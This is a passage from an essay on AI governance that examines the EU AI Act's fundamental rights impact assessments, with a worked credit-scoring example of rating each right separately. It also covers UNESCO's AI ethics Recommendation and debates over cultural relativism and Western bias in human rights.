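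A power to delay seems more defensible than a full veto. If the council objected, the city would have to stop until the elected city council had debated the objection, voted to override it, and published its reasons. Elected members answer to welfare recipients and to everyone else who pays for the system. In Amsterdam, this would have brought the question to them in spring 2022, a year before they heard about the pilot. IJmker wanted that kind of debate on matters such as when profiling is justified, which she said "you cannot put into a checkbox".

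A body with such a power to delay the city's projects should not depend on the city's goodwill for its existence. In January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check, and the two decisions may be unrelated. The city would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients while it prepared a replacement.

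Even a veto would only have let the council refuse what officials proposed. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the need to document every change in a person's circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such an algorithm would probably need much of the same personal data, so the council's privacy objection might apply again. But the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation.

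## Legal rights as the standard: Europe's fundamental rights impact assessment

Amsterdam chose to assess Smart Check's effect on human rights. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require many public bodies and some companies to assess how certain AI systems affect fundamental rights before they start using them. The standard is the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose protections include privacy, equal treatment and access to a court. A welfare claimant or loan applicant has these rights whether or not anyone involved with the system values them.

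### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the act places this duty on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than on the providers that make it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the article, which requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess high-risk systems before using them. The same requirement applies to any deployer whose system judges people's creditworthiness or sets the price of their life or health insurance.

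The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, also lists exam scoring and CV-sorting software as high-risk. But Article 27 usually won't apply to a private employer that ranks applicants with software like HireVue's, while it will apply to a city council that uses the same software. This is odd for the applicant, who may need either job equally badly. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also notes that the article doesn't cover every cloud contract, data centre or partnership between AI companies.

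The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act, and updates them when something changes.

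This is mainly a duty to assess and report. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the article implements the assessment of rights only indirectly, and the article's list of required contents names no specific right. The article also does not require a deployer that finds a severe risk to stop. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required this if the deployer could not find a way to mitigate the risk, and it would have covered far more deployers. Mantelero (2024), a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, traces what the final text left out and considers its sanctions weak.

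Deployers originally had until August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, gave them sixteen more months, until December 2027. The European Commission confirms the new date in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the deadline.

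That announcement, from 16 November 2026, also opened a consultation on a draft template, which the Commission's AI Office wrote with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template is a questionnaire that follows the order of Article 27's list. A draft notice explains who must do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked for volunteers to try the template on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and will be able to fill it in with an online tool.

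A standard form makes it harder to skip a question, but the answers can still be empty. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights (DIHR), warns that it is tempting and dangerous to reduce the assessment to a checklist. The act also doesn't specify how a deployer should judge the size of a risk, so assessors need a method for doing this.

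### Rating each right separately

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out such a method for researchers who apply for EU funding. Mantelero prepared the note for the Commission's research department, but it carries a legal notice that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", so banks and city councils need not follow it. The note is also slightly dated. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), its web sources were last consulted in the first half of 2024, and it does not mention the Omnibus.

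The assessor begins by describing the system, its purpose and the people it could affect, and then picks out the rights at stake. An annex helps with this by giving examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the Charter. For each right, the assessor then asks four questions. How probable is the harm? How many of the people concerned could it reach (their exposure)? How grave would it be? How much effort would it take to overcome the harm and reverse its effects? The answer to each is low, medium, high or very high, and the assessor combines them in stages:

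probability and exposure → likelihood

gravity and effort → severity

likelihood and severity → risk to that right

Each arrow means looking up a pair of levels in a table, so the method involves no arithmetic. The assessor never combines the results for different rights into a total or an average. If a risk is too high, the deployer changes the system or how they use it, and the assessor then reassesses the affected right to find the residual risk.

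Many organisations already carry out data protection impact assessments under EU privacy law, and these assessments are supposed to consider other rights as well. Mantelero argues in his note that assessors seldom do this properly, because they end up justifying their decisions in terms of data protection. A bank could, for example, store an applicant's data flawlessly and still refuse her a loan because of where she was born.

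### A credit score, right by right

In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that the lender Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against a man by refusing him credit using a statistical score based partly on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The tribunal banned the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year and uses an AI model to reject some of them. About 400 applicants have recently moved to the country. Most of these belong to ethnic minorities, and their credit histories are short. Of the 400, 300 would repay a loan, but the model rejects 240 of those 300, or 80%. Among all the other applicants who would repay, it rejects 10%. An assessor might rate the model as follows:

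| Right | What the assessor finds | Likelihood | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | the bank collects little and stores it securely | low | low | low |
| Private life | the model uses nothing about habits or relationships | low | low | low |
| Consumer protection | the bank explains its terms clearly | low | low | low |
| Effective remedy | applicants can complain but cannot see how others fared | medium | medium | medium |
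| Non-discrimination | the model rejects most recent migrants who would repay | high | high | high |

The last row would worry any regulator. Now suppose the bank prefers a single figure, so it scores low as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and very high as 4, and takes the average:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 1.6

The average rounds to medium, which hides the high risk of discrimination. The bank could lower the average further without helping any migrants. If a clearer complaints procedure reduced the risk in that area to low, the average would fall to 1.4, which rounds to low. Adding two rights that the model barely affects, such as freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, would have much the same effect, just as adding the software company did in the essay software example.

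The numbers are also arbitrary. A rival model that poses a low risk to one of the five rights and a medium risk to the other four averages 1.8, so the bank's model looks safer at 1.6. But calling risks "low" or "high" doesn't imply that the levels are evenly spaced. If each level counts three times as much as the one below it (1, 3, 9, 27), the bank's model averages 3.0 and the rival 2.6, so the rival looks safer even though neither model has changed.

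Mantelero uses credit scoring to argue against such trade-offs. A rejected migrant gains nothing from the bank respecting everybody's privacy, so it would be strange to let that respect offset the rejection. His method still allows some trade-offs within a single right, where a low likelihood can offset a very high severity, depending on how the table combines them.

Exposure also depends on which population the assessor measures it against. The 240 wrongly rejected migrants are 80% of the recent migrants who would repay but only 2.4% of all applicants, so an assessor who uses all applicants could call the exposure low. For discrimination, the affected group seems to be the right population, because otherwise the treatment of a minority would matter less the smaller the minority was.

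To reduce the risk, the bank might let people with short histories submit rent payments and foreign bank records, and have an employee review every rejection in this group. If a new test then finds that the bank rejects 25% of the migrants who would repay, the assessor might lower the risk of discrimination to medium. But the bank is now collecting more personal data, so the risk in the first row may rise. It therefore makes sense to rate every right again after each change. Somebody still has to decide whether a medium risk is acceptable, because the scale doesn't set that threshold.

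### Trials in Catalonia

Mantelero tested an earlier version of the method with Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, which presented it to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. Data protection officers from public and private organisations worked on it with him. According to the Politecnico di Torino's *FRIA model* (2025), the trials covered education, worker management, healthcare and welfare, and people with the appropriate background could complete a first round with limited effort. The university and the authority both have an interest in the model's success, but the trials are still useful evidence that such assessments need not be a heavy burden.

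The authority has since turned the method into free software. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes a desktop program, released on 7 October 2026, that leads the user through six steps, from describing the system to recalculating the residual risk after mitigation. The program keeps the data on the user's computer and exports a report. APDCAT acknowledges that the results depend on what the organisation enters. For organisations that must assess both fundamental rights and data protection, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, the same network of data protection officers, combines the two assessments. It includes a question about whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same results.

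### The Council of Europe's alternative

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, has its own method, HUDERIA, which its committee on AI adopted in November 2024. It covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. Governments may adapt it or ignore it. The assessor analyses the context, engages with stakeholders, assesses the risks and draws up a mitigation plan.

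HUDERIA's assessors ask much the same four questions as Mantelero's: how grave a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed and how probable it is. However, HUDERIA treats the number of people as part of severity, while Mantelero treats it as part of likelihood. The same four answers could therefore lead to different ratings, for example when an error is unlikely but would affect every applicant at once. HUDERIA also gives stakeholders a more prominent place, since engaging them is one of its four main elements.

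The Alan Turing Institute's 2021 proposal for HUDERIA added up points for gravity, reach and likelihood. Mantelero criticised that proposal, but the criticism does not necessarily apply to the version the committee later adopted.

### Rights, ethics and the people affected

Mantelero distinguishes two ways in which a system can be unacceptable. It can conflict with the ethical values of the groups in which it is used, or with the rights and freedoms of the people it affects. The first standard is stakeholder-relative, since values may differ from town to town, while the second is universal, at least within the EU.

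A city might cover its streets with sensors, comply fully with privacy law, and still create a place where its residents do not want to live. No court could settle whether they ought to want to live there. Mantelero's note therefore combines the rights assessment with an ethics assessment rather than replacing one with the other.

This division also affects the purpose of participation. A community has to take part in assessing whether a system fits its values, because those values are the standard. When the assessment is about whether the system violates a right, affected people mainly contribute evidence. A majority of them cannot vote the right away, so it protects a minority even without others' support.

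That evidence matters because how severe a harm is depends on people's circumstances. Being refused a €3,000 loan is a nuisance for someone who wanted a new kitchen, but a taxi driver who needs the money to repair her car may lose her livelihood. The same right is at stake in both cases, but the assessor can't rate the harm without knowing something about the applicants' lives.

Article 27 makes participation optional. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the act, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. Parliament's draft would have required most deployers to seek such input and allow six weeks for replies. A bank can now comply without speaking to any borrowers, which seems a serious weakness because the assessment depends on knowing how badly being refused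 a loan would hurt them.

### The case for using rights

Why use rights at all, when companies and researchers have published so many ethical principles? Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, object that AI researchers often assume a consensus about values that does not exist. They propose human rights as an explicit set of values that people across cultures already recognise. They also think that rights draw attention away from the machine and its biases and towards the people it harms. An assessor who starts from rights asks who is harmed, how, and what would help them. (Whether human rights are truly universal is a separate dispute.)

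Mantelero makes a more legal argument. Words such as "beneficence" can mean different things to a utilitarian and a believer in strict duties, and a company can adopt whichever meaning suits it. No court or comparable body decides what "responsible AI" means, whereas rights have clearer and more stable meanings because charters define them and courts have applied them to actual disputes. In 2023, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, in which case the agency must meet stricter data protection rules.

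People can also enforce their rights in court, as campaigners did when they stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. A judge can order a company or a government to stop a violation. Someone who finds that a company has broken its own ethical principles can usually only complain.

Finally, rights protect people who would lose a vote. An assessment based on opinion would have to give some weight to the Moral Machine visitors' preference for executives over homeless people. The bank's model might please most of its customers if it lowered their interest rates, but under the Charter, their satisfaction does not excuse discrimination against the migrants. This is probably the best reason to prefer rights when the affected people are few or unpopular.

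### When rights conflict

These advantages are smaller when rights conflict, as they often do. To find out whether its model discriminates, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to ethnic minorities. Collecting that information intrudes on their privacy, and some will reasonably fear how the bank might use it. HireVue had the same problem with data on religion and disability.

European law has a procedure for such conflicts. Under the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. If the bank could test the model with voluntary answers from a sample of applicants, recording the ethnicity of all 10,000 would be unnecessary. If it does need those data, it could keep them from the staff who decide on loans and delete them after the test.

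The procedure rules out the worst options and obliges the bank to look for less intrusive ones, which gives an auditor more than a colour-coded grid does. Someone must still judge whether the gain is worth the remaining intrusion, and reasonable people can disagree about that, as Amsterdam and its Participation Council did about Smart Check.

Rating privacy and non-discrimination separately doesn't resolve the conflict between them, but it helps because the bank has to write down what it is sacrificing. If the bank starts by balancing them, it can describe a serious intrusion as minor because it serves a good cause.

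### When assessors disagree

Two assessors may rate the same refusal differently, one as medium because the applicant can try another bank and the other as high because other banks use similar models. In its disclaimer on Mantelero's note, the Commission acknowledges that ethics reviewers may well assess very similar projects differently. Verbal levels avoid false precision but can conceal disagreement, since two people may agree on "high" and mean different things by it.

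Mantelero looks to agreement among experts to limit the assessor's influence on the ratings. Experts can compare a case with earlier judgments and explain in writing what they think sets it apart, and critics can then challenge the explanation. This is a fair reply, and opinion surveys and stakeholder matrices have the same problem. But experts with similar training may agree because they share a blind spot. The Catalan trials showed that people can complete the assessment, but measuring the assessor's influence would require several teams to rate the same systems independently.

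### The deployer assesses itself

A more practical worry is that the bank that profits from the model also decides how risky it is. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how close the two roles can be. It proposes a questionnaire and a matrix for these assessments and tries them on a case called LoanLens. Seven of its ten authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the other three work for universities. Nothing suggests that they assessed the system too leniently, but a rejected borrower could reasonably want someone with no connection to a bank to check the result.

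The usual defence of making the deployer write the assessment is that it knows best how it will use the system. Harm often comes from how people use a system, as when a clerk never overrules its score, and an outsider would need the deployer's help to discover this. Writing the assessment may also force the deployer's managers to consider a question they would otherwise leave to the software company.

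Both points support having the deployer write the first draft, but they do not show that its judgement should be final. Under Article 27, completed questionnaires go to the market surveillance authority, but an authority that receives hundreds of them may do little more than file them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that independent regulators, workers' representatives and affected communities need enough information to test whether the safeguards work in practice. For the bank, this would mean disclosing at least the 80% and 10% figures, since a regulator who sees only the word "medium" cannot tell whether the bank has rated itself too leniently.

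*Regulating AI Agents* notes that deployers must give affected people a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision. But an explanation of one refusal will rarely expose discrimination, because the applicant would have to compare it with hundreds of others. The assessment could reveal discrimination that no individual complaint can, but only if someone outside the bank can read it.

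### Harms that match no right

Suppose the bank also charges people more if they apply after midnight, because its model predicts that they are slightly less likely to repay. This seems unfair to a nurse who works late shifts. Yet applying at night is not a characteristic like sex or ethnicity, the bank may have obtained the data lawfully, and nobody has a right to a cheap loan. An assessor checking this against the Charter might find little to report. The same is true of the job applicant whom many employers reject because they all use similar software, since each employer may respect all her rights.

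One reply is that rights can be read broadly. The Charter prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists, so new grounds can be added, and human dignity could cover a great deal. But an assessor who stretches dignity to cover night-time pricing gives up the advantage of settled meaning, because no court has read it that way and another assessor could just as easily refuse to. A deployer could then fairly complain that it had no way to know the rule in advance.

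Mantelero's division between rights and ethics allows a better reply. The assessor can report that the surcharge violates no clear right and then ask, in the ethics assessment, whether borrowers and the wider community find it acceptable. If they don't, the bank has a reason to drop it, and lawmakers may have a reason to ban it. But the nurse cannot sue on the basis of that finding, and Article 27 does not require the bank to ask whether people find the surcharge acceptable.

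## One standard for all countries: UNESCO's Recommendation and the charge of Western bias

In November 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, adopted an ethical standard on AI for 193 countries. The 27 countries covered by the EU Charter share a court that interprets it, but these 193 have no such court for the UNESCO standard. Some critics think that any standard meant for so many countries must be Western values presented as universal.

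### How 193 states agreed on a text

Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) quotes Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, recalling that many had thought common ground "extremely hard if not impossible" to reach. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how the states reached agreement. Twenty-four independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions wrote a first draft in spring 2020 and revised it after a worldwide consultation. Representatives of 102 member states then negotiated online in April and June 2021. Between the two sessions, they spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments.

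The member states adopted the text by acclamation, according to UNESCO (2023), so no government had to cast a recorded vote. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time and attended only as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. It asks governments to introduce impact assessments, provide remedies for discrimination and generally leave life-and-death decisions to humans. It says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also says that public authorities should prohibit any of their own AI systems that would violate human rights, which is more than Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires. Article 27 is law, but states apply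 the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that Russia proposed.

Several disputes concerned how much room to leave for local values. One paragraph asks states to give full weight to religious traditions and local customs, while recognising that human rights are universal and take precedence. Iran and Russia tried to delete the precedence of human rights, and Russia also tried to delete the customs and traditions. The other states kept both, because they saw the paragraph as a delicate compromise. The passage on quality of life works the same way. Individuals and groups may define a good life for themselves, provided that their definition doesn't violate anyone's rights or dignity. Human rights therefore serve as a floor, meaning a set of minimum requirements that no local preference may override. (Business ethicists have proposed similar minimum norms for companies that work abroad.)

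The negotiators also limited what counts as a right. Some governments wanted to keep to the list in the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. So the final text says people should know when an algorithm has informed a decision, but does not call this a right.

### Turning one text into local judgements

At a forum in Prague in December 2022, UNESCO launched two tools for applying the Recommendation. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country, including its laws, institutions, education and infrastructure. UNESCO says member states had asked for a way to tell how far along they were.

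Assessors can apply the same standard to the same system and reach different verdicts in different countries. Under the Recommendation, a use of AI must not exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim and must suit its context. An assessor could therefore object to the exam software filming students at home in Country A, where they can easily reach an exam hall, but not in Country B, where many cannot.

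A readiness assessment does not judge any system. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* (2023) quotes Gabriela Ramos, then an assistant director-general, as saying that there is "no one size fits all" approach because countries have different preferences and attitudes to risk. Fifty countries were working on readiness assessments that year, including India, whose report came out in February 2026. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* describes consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) summarises Cambodia's report, which found that the country was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws but had no finished national AI strategy.

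Angola presented its results in June 2026. The consultant who ran the six-month study found the country prepared on 50.9% of the indicators, partly prepared on 32.7% and unprepared on 16%. The headline figure in allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026) is the sum of the first two. If partial preparation counted for half, Angola would score about 67%. None of these figures measures whether an Angolan bank or ministry uses AI fairly, since a country with excellent laws can still use a bad welfare algorithm.

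Governments can also decline to take part. During the negotiations Russia argued that evaluating states was not UNESCO's job. The other states disagreed, but the final text offers the tools only to "interested" members. Some governments value the assessment partly because it leaves them in charge. AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy* quotes a Lao minister who called the assessment a "strategic compass" for building AI that respects the country's cultural identity.

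UNESCO and Saudi Arabia hosted the latest forum on the Recommendation in Riyadh in September 2026. The head of the Saudi data and AI authority said there that countries should share common principles but fit policies to their own priorities and cultures (杨, 2026, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*). Nearly every government could endorse that position, even those that disagree about which principles must stay common.

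### Counting principles

Defenders of a worldwide standard often point out that lists of AI principles resemble one another. In 2019 the ethicists Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 such lists and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 lists, but no principle appeared in all 84. The lists also differed over what each principle meant and whom it applied to. Hardly any came from Africa or South America, so the agreement was mostly among richer countries.

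Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, noticed that researchers who looked for common principles had not all identified the same ones. The four reviews they discuss, including one by Jobin and her co-authors, agreed on only one core principle, justice and fairness. They then compared 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019, 14 written by public bodies, 14 by experts and 12 by companies. The table gives the share of each group's guidelines that mention each principle.

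| Principle | Public bodies | Experts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 85.7% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Explainability | 92.9% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Freedom | 71.4% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 71.4% | 42.9% | 8.3% |
| Sustainability | 57.1% | 35.7% | 16.7% |

Counting how many guidelines mention a principle is a poor way to choose core principles, because the result can depend on how many companies published guidelines, which has no bearing on whether AI should respect people's freedom. Ten public bodies, nine groups of experts and no companies mention freedom. That is 19 guidelines out of 40, or 47.5%, just short of a majority. If the sample had included three fewer companies, the share would have been 19 out of 37, or about 51%, and freedom would have had a majority.

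With so few documents, small differences mean little. The gap between public bodies and experts on freedom is a single guideline. Five companies also endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom, so not naming freedom separately isn't necessarily a rejection of it. But Rudschies and colleagues found no principle that companies stressed more than the other two groups did, and the principles companies favoured tended to be ones the law already required or engineers knew how to implement.

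Rudschies and colleagues want the different groups to debate principles until they find terms acceptable to everyone. They hope that principles based purely on self-interest would not survive the debate. This may be too optimistic, because a company that leaves a duty to protect democracy off its own list because it dislikes that duty could also refuse to accept it in a debate. The agreed terms would then omit the same contested principles.

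### Agreeing on a word

Even if every country accepts fairness, Country A's assessor could reject the exam software because it wrongly flags darker-skinned students twice as often as lighter-skinned students. Country B's assessor could approve it under the 80% rule of thumb, because honest darker-skinned students go unflagged at least 80% as often as honest lighter-skinned students. Both can truthfully report that they applied UNESCO's principle of fairness, because the Recommendation calls for "all reasonable efforts" to minimise discriminatory outcomes but does not specify how to measure them.

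This kind of disagreement need not be cultural, since two assessors in the same office could have it. But a shared word can also hide a disagreement between countries with different political systems. China, a UNESCO member, joined in adopting a text that opposes social scoring, although Chinese authorities had spent years building what they call a social credit system, which rates or blacklists people and companies for various kinds of conduct. A Chinese official could argue that the system isn't social scoring in UNESCO's sense, and the Recommendation contains no definition that would settle the matter.

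Agreement on wording still has some use, because a citizen who thinks her government is breaking the rule can quote it to officials who have already accepted it. They then have to explain why their system is an exception, which is harder than denying that the rule applies to them.

### The anthropologists' objection

In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting the Universal Declaration, the American Anthropological Association sent it a statement written mainly by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits. The statement asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings and not merely express the values of Western Europe and America. It made three claims:

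1. People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences.
2. Science has discovered no way of ranking cultures, and this supports respecting their differences.
3. Values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's beliefs will be less applicable to humanity as a whole.

The anthropologists had a political reason to worry. Colonial governments had long justified their rule by claiming to bring civilisation to people who lacked it, and several of the states drafting the declaration still had colonies.

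But the second claim doesn't support respect. If nobody can rank cultures, nobody can show that a tolerant culture is better than one that conquers its neighbours. The statement also allowed an exception where governments deny citizens political participation or conquer weaker peoples. In those cases, outsiders may appeal to underlying cultural values to help the people there see what their governments are doing. Another anthropologist, Julian Steward, soon objected that this looked like a loophole for condemning Nazi Germany, and that it wrecked the rest of the argument. He seems right. In 1999 the association adopted a new declaration that supports human rights while defending people's capacity for culture.

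### Objections from other traditions

The worry about Western bias has persisted since the 1947 statement. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) describes how critics of colonialism have challenged assumptions behind most AI principles, such as autonomy and the individual as the holder of rights. The engineers' association IEEE conceded that its AI guidelines might lean towards Western ethics. It named Buddhism, Ubuntu and Shinto as alternatives but gave no guidance on what to do when they conflict.

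Ubuntu, a southern African tradition, holds that a person is a person through other people. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi argues that Western thought has equated being a person with being rational, and that AI inherits this mistake. An assessor who agreed might consider the claimants a welfare fraud model wrongly flags, but also ask whether the model makes neighbours suspicious of one another. A table with one row for each individual right could easily miss that harm.

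Amana Raquib and colleagues (2022) propose an Islamic ethics of AI that draws on the virtues and on the higher purposes of Islamic law, which jurists have traditionally listed as protecting faith, life, intellect, family and property. An assessor could use the protection of intellect to criticise an app that leaves its users distracted and gullible, even if they freely chose to download it. Confucian writers on technology, such as Pak-Hang Wong, emphasise harmony and the duties that come with people's roles. A Confucian assessor might ask whether a care robot helps adult children look after their parents or gives them an excuse to stay away.

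These are valuable additions, but none of them requires relativism. Someone who says that a person is a person through other people is making a claim about everyone, including Westerners. Such a critic disagrees with Western liberals about what the universal standard should contain, without denying that there can be one.

UNESCO's negotiators accepted a little of this. When Britain asked where a paragraph about human interconnectedness came from, UNESCO answered that Ubuntu had inspired it. The paragraph says that every human belongs to a greater whole, which thrives when all its parts can thrive. But it is listed among the Recommendation's values, where it guides interpretation, and the Recommendation gives assessors no test for whether a system weakens people's bonds with each other.

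### Governments and dissenters

Asian governments raised a related objection before the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. According to Lewis and colleagues, the advocates of "Asian values" accepted that human rights are universal but wanted countries to interpret them in light of their own histories, cultures and religions. They put the community ahead of the individual and economic rights ahead of political ones, and they stressed respect for elders and tradition and the duties that come with a person's role.

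This position is reasonable in the abstract, since a poor country might well fund clinics before an agency for auditing algorithms. But a government can also present what suits it as its people's culture. Lewis and colleagues discuss reports that most Chinese people support social credit, and say it is unclear whether these reflect a communitarian outlook or a reluctance to criticise the government. Where criticism is risky, it is hard to tell the two apart using surveys.

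Confucius is hard to cite in support of the system. In the *Analects* he says that if a ruler governs people by regulations and punishments, they will try to stay out of trouble but will have no sense of shame. That sounds like an argument against scoring citizens' behaviour. Every large tradition contains disputes of this sort, so an assessor who defers to "the culture" has to choose whose version of it to use.

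Dissenters often appeal to rights. When Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for the Vienna conference, more than a hundred non-governmental organisations from the region issued their own declaration, insisting that rights are universal and that culture does not excuse violations of women's rights. In 2017 India's Supreme Court ruled in a case that K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired Indian judge, had brought over the government's biometric identity scheme. The court unanimously held that Indians have a fundamental right to privacy, and rejected the argument that privacy concerns only the elite. It would be odd to describe the right Puttaswamy defended as a foreign value.

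Dissent within a culture shows that its members don't share a single opinion that an assessor could look up. Even the Moral Machine's country clusters are averages, and a person in the Eastern cluster may have more in common with a Canadian than with her neighbour. Dissent doesn't prove the dissenters right, though, because people in every country also reject human rights.

### Who wrote the Universal Declaration?

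The charge of Western bias also depends on history. The commission that drafted the Universal Declaration had an American chair, Eleanor Roosevelt, but the Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang was its vice-chair and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik its rapporteur. Chang drew on Confucian ideas and helped keep references to God and nature out of the text, so that people with different beliefs could accept it. Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings". Latin American delegates pressed for social and economic rights.

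The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, with 48 states in favor, none against and eight abstaining. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because it objected to a right to change one's religion. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan cited the Quran in defending that right. South Africa, which was building apartheid, also abstained.

This record refutes the claim that Westerners wrote the declaration by themselves. It doesn't show that the whole world agreed to it, because most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote. Many of those countries ratified human rights treaties after independence, which is better evidence of acceptance, although governments sometimes ratify treaties they don't intend to keep.

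An idea's origin does not settle whether it is correct or useful. Algebra is as valid in Norway as in Baghdad, where al-Khwarizmi wrote about it. The origin of a standard is more useful as a warning about what it may omit, since people who write rules tend to overlook problems they have never had.

### The same rule for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls described one way that people who disagree about God, the self and the state could share a standard. In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and moral theories accept the same principles, each group for its own reasons. Rawls developed the idea for a single democratic society and proposed only a short list of human rights for the world as a whole. Later writers, such as Charles Taylor, applied overlapping consensus to human rights across cultures.

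A liberal can accept a rule against secretly filming people in their homes because each person has a right to control her private life. A Muslim can support the same rule by citing the Quran, which tells believers not to spy on one another or enter other people's houses without permission. A follower of Ubuntu can support it on the grounds that secret watching destroys trust. They don't need to agree on which reason is right before they adopt the rule.

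Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only while it lacks the power to do better. The negotiations over the Recommendation seem to have produced a mixture of the two. States from every region supported most of the text, and many praised its approach to human rights. But Iran and Russia tried to remove the precedence given to human rights, which suggests that they accepted the result without sharing the reason for it. Some of the governments also negotiated on behalf of citizens they had never allowed to vote.

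People who sincerely agree on a rule for different reasons can still disagree about how it applies. The exam software films a student's younger brother because the two share a bedroom. A family that thinks privacy belongs to each person would want the brother to have a say, while a family that thinks it belongs to the household may accept the father's permission. Both families accept the rule about filming at home, but an assessor still has to decide which view of privacy to apply. An overlapping consensus is therefore most useful for cases that every tradition rejects, such as a hidden camera, and less useful when the traditions' reasons lead to different judgements.

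### What does disagreement prove?

The relativist's case against a single standard often starts from the facts of disagreement:

1. Cultures disagree about what AI may do to people.
2. If cultures disagree about a moral question, no answer is correct for all of them.
3. So no single standard for AI is correct for all cultures.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise is false as stated. Doctors once disagreed about whether draining a patient's blood cures a fever, and those who thought it did were wrong. Societies have also disagreed about slavery, and showing that none of them was mistaken would take a further argument.

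In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that scientists usually disagree because they lack evidence, whereas people's moral views seem to reflect the way of life they grew up in. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. On this view, the best explanation of moral disagreement is that there are no objective moral facts.

This argument is much better, but it has limits. Some disputes about AI come from different beliefs about how well a system works, or from different circumstances, such as the distance to an exam hall. Others come from self-interest, as when an official defends a system that keeps him in power. Mackie's explanation also doesn't especially support relativism, because he concluded that all claims to objective moral truth are false, including the claim that each culture's values are correct for its own members. Governments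 can still have good reasons to agree on a rule that nobody considers objectively true, as they do with air traffic control.

The critic might instead appeal to tolerance and say that no culture should impose its values on another. If this duty binds every culture, it is a universal standard, and the critic has accepted that such standards are possible. If it binds only cultures that already value tolerance, then a government that forces its surveillance technology on a weaker neighbour may have done nothing wrong by its own standards. A relativist can consistently say that tolerance is a value of her own society. But then her objection to UNESCO relies on the values of one society, which is the fault she found in the Recommendation.

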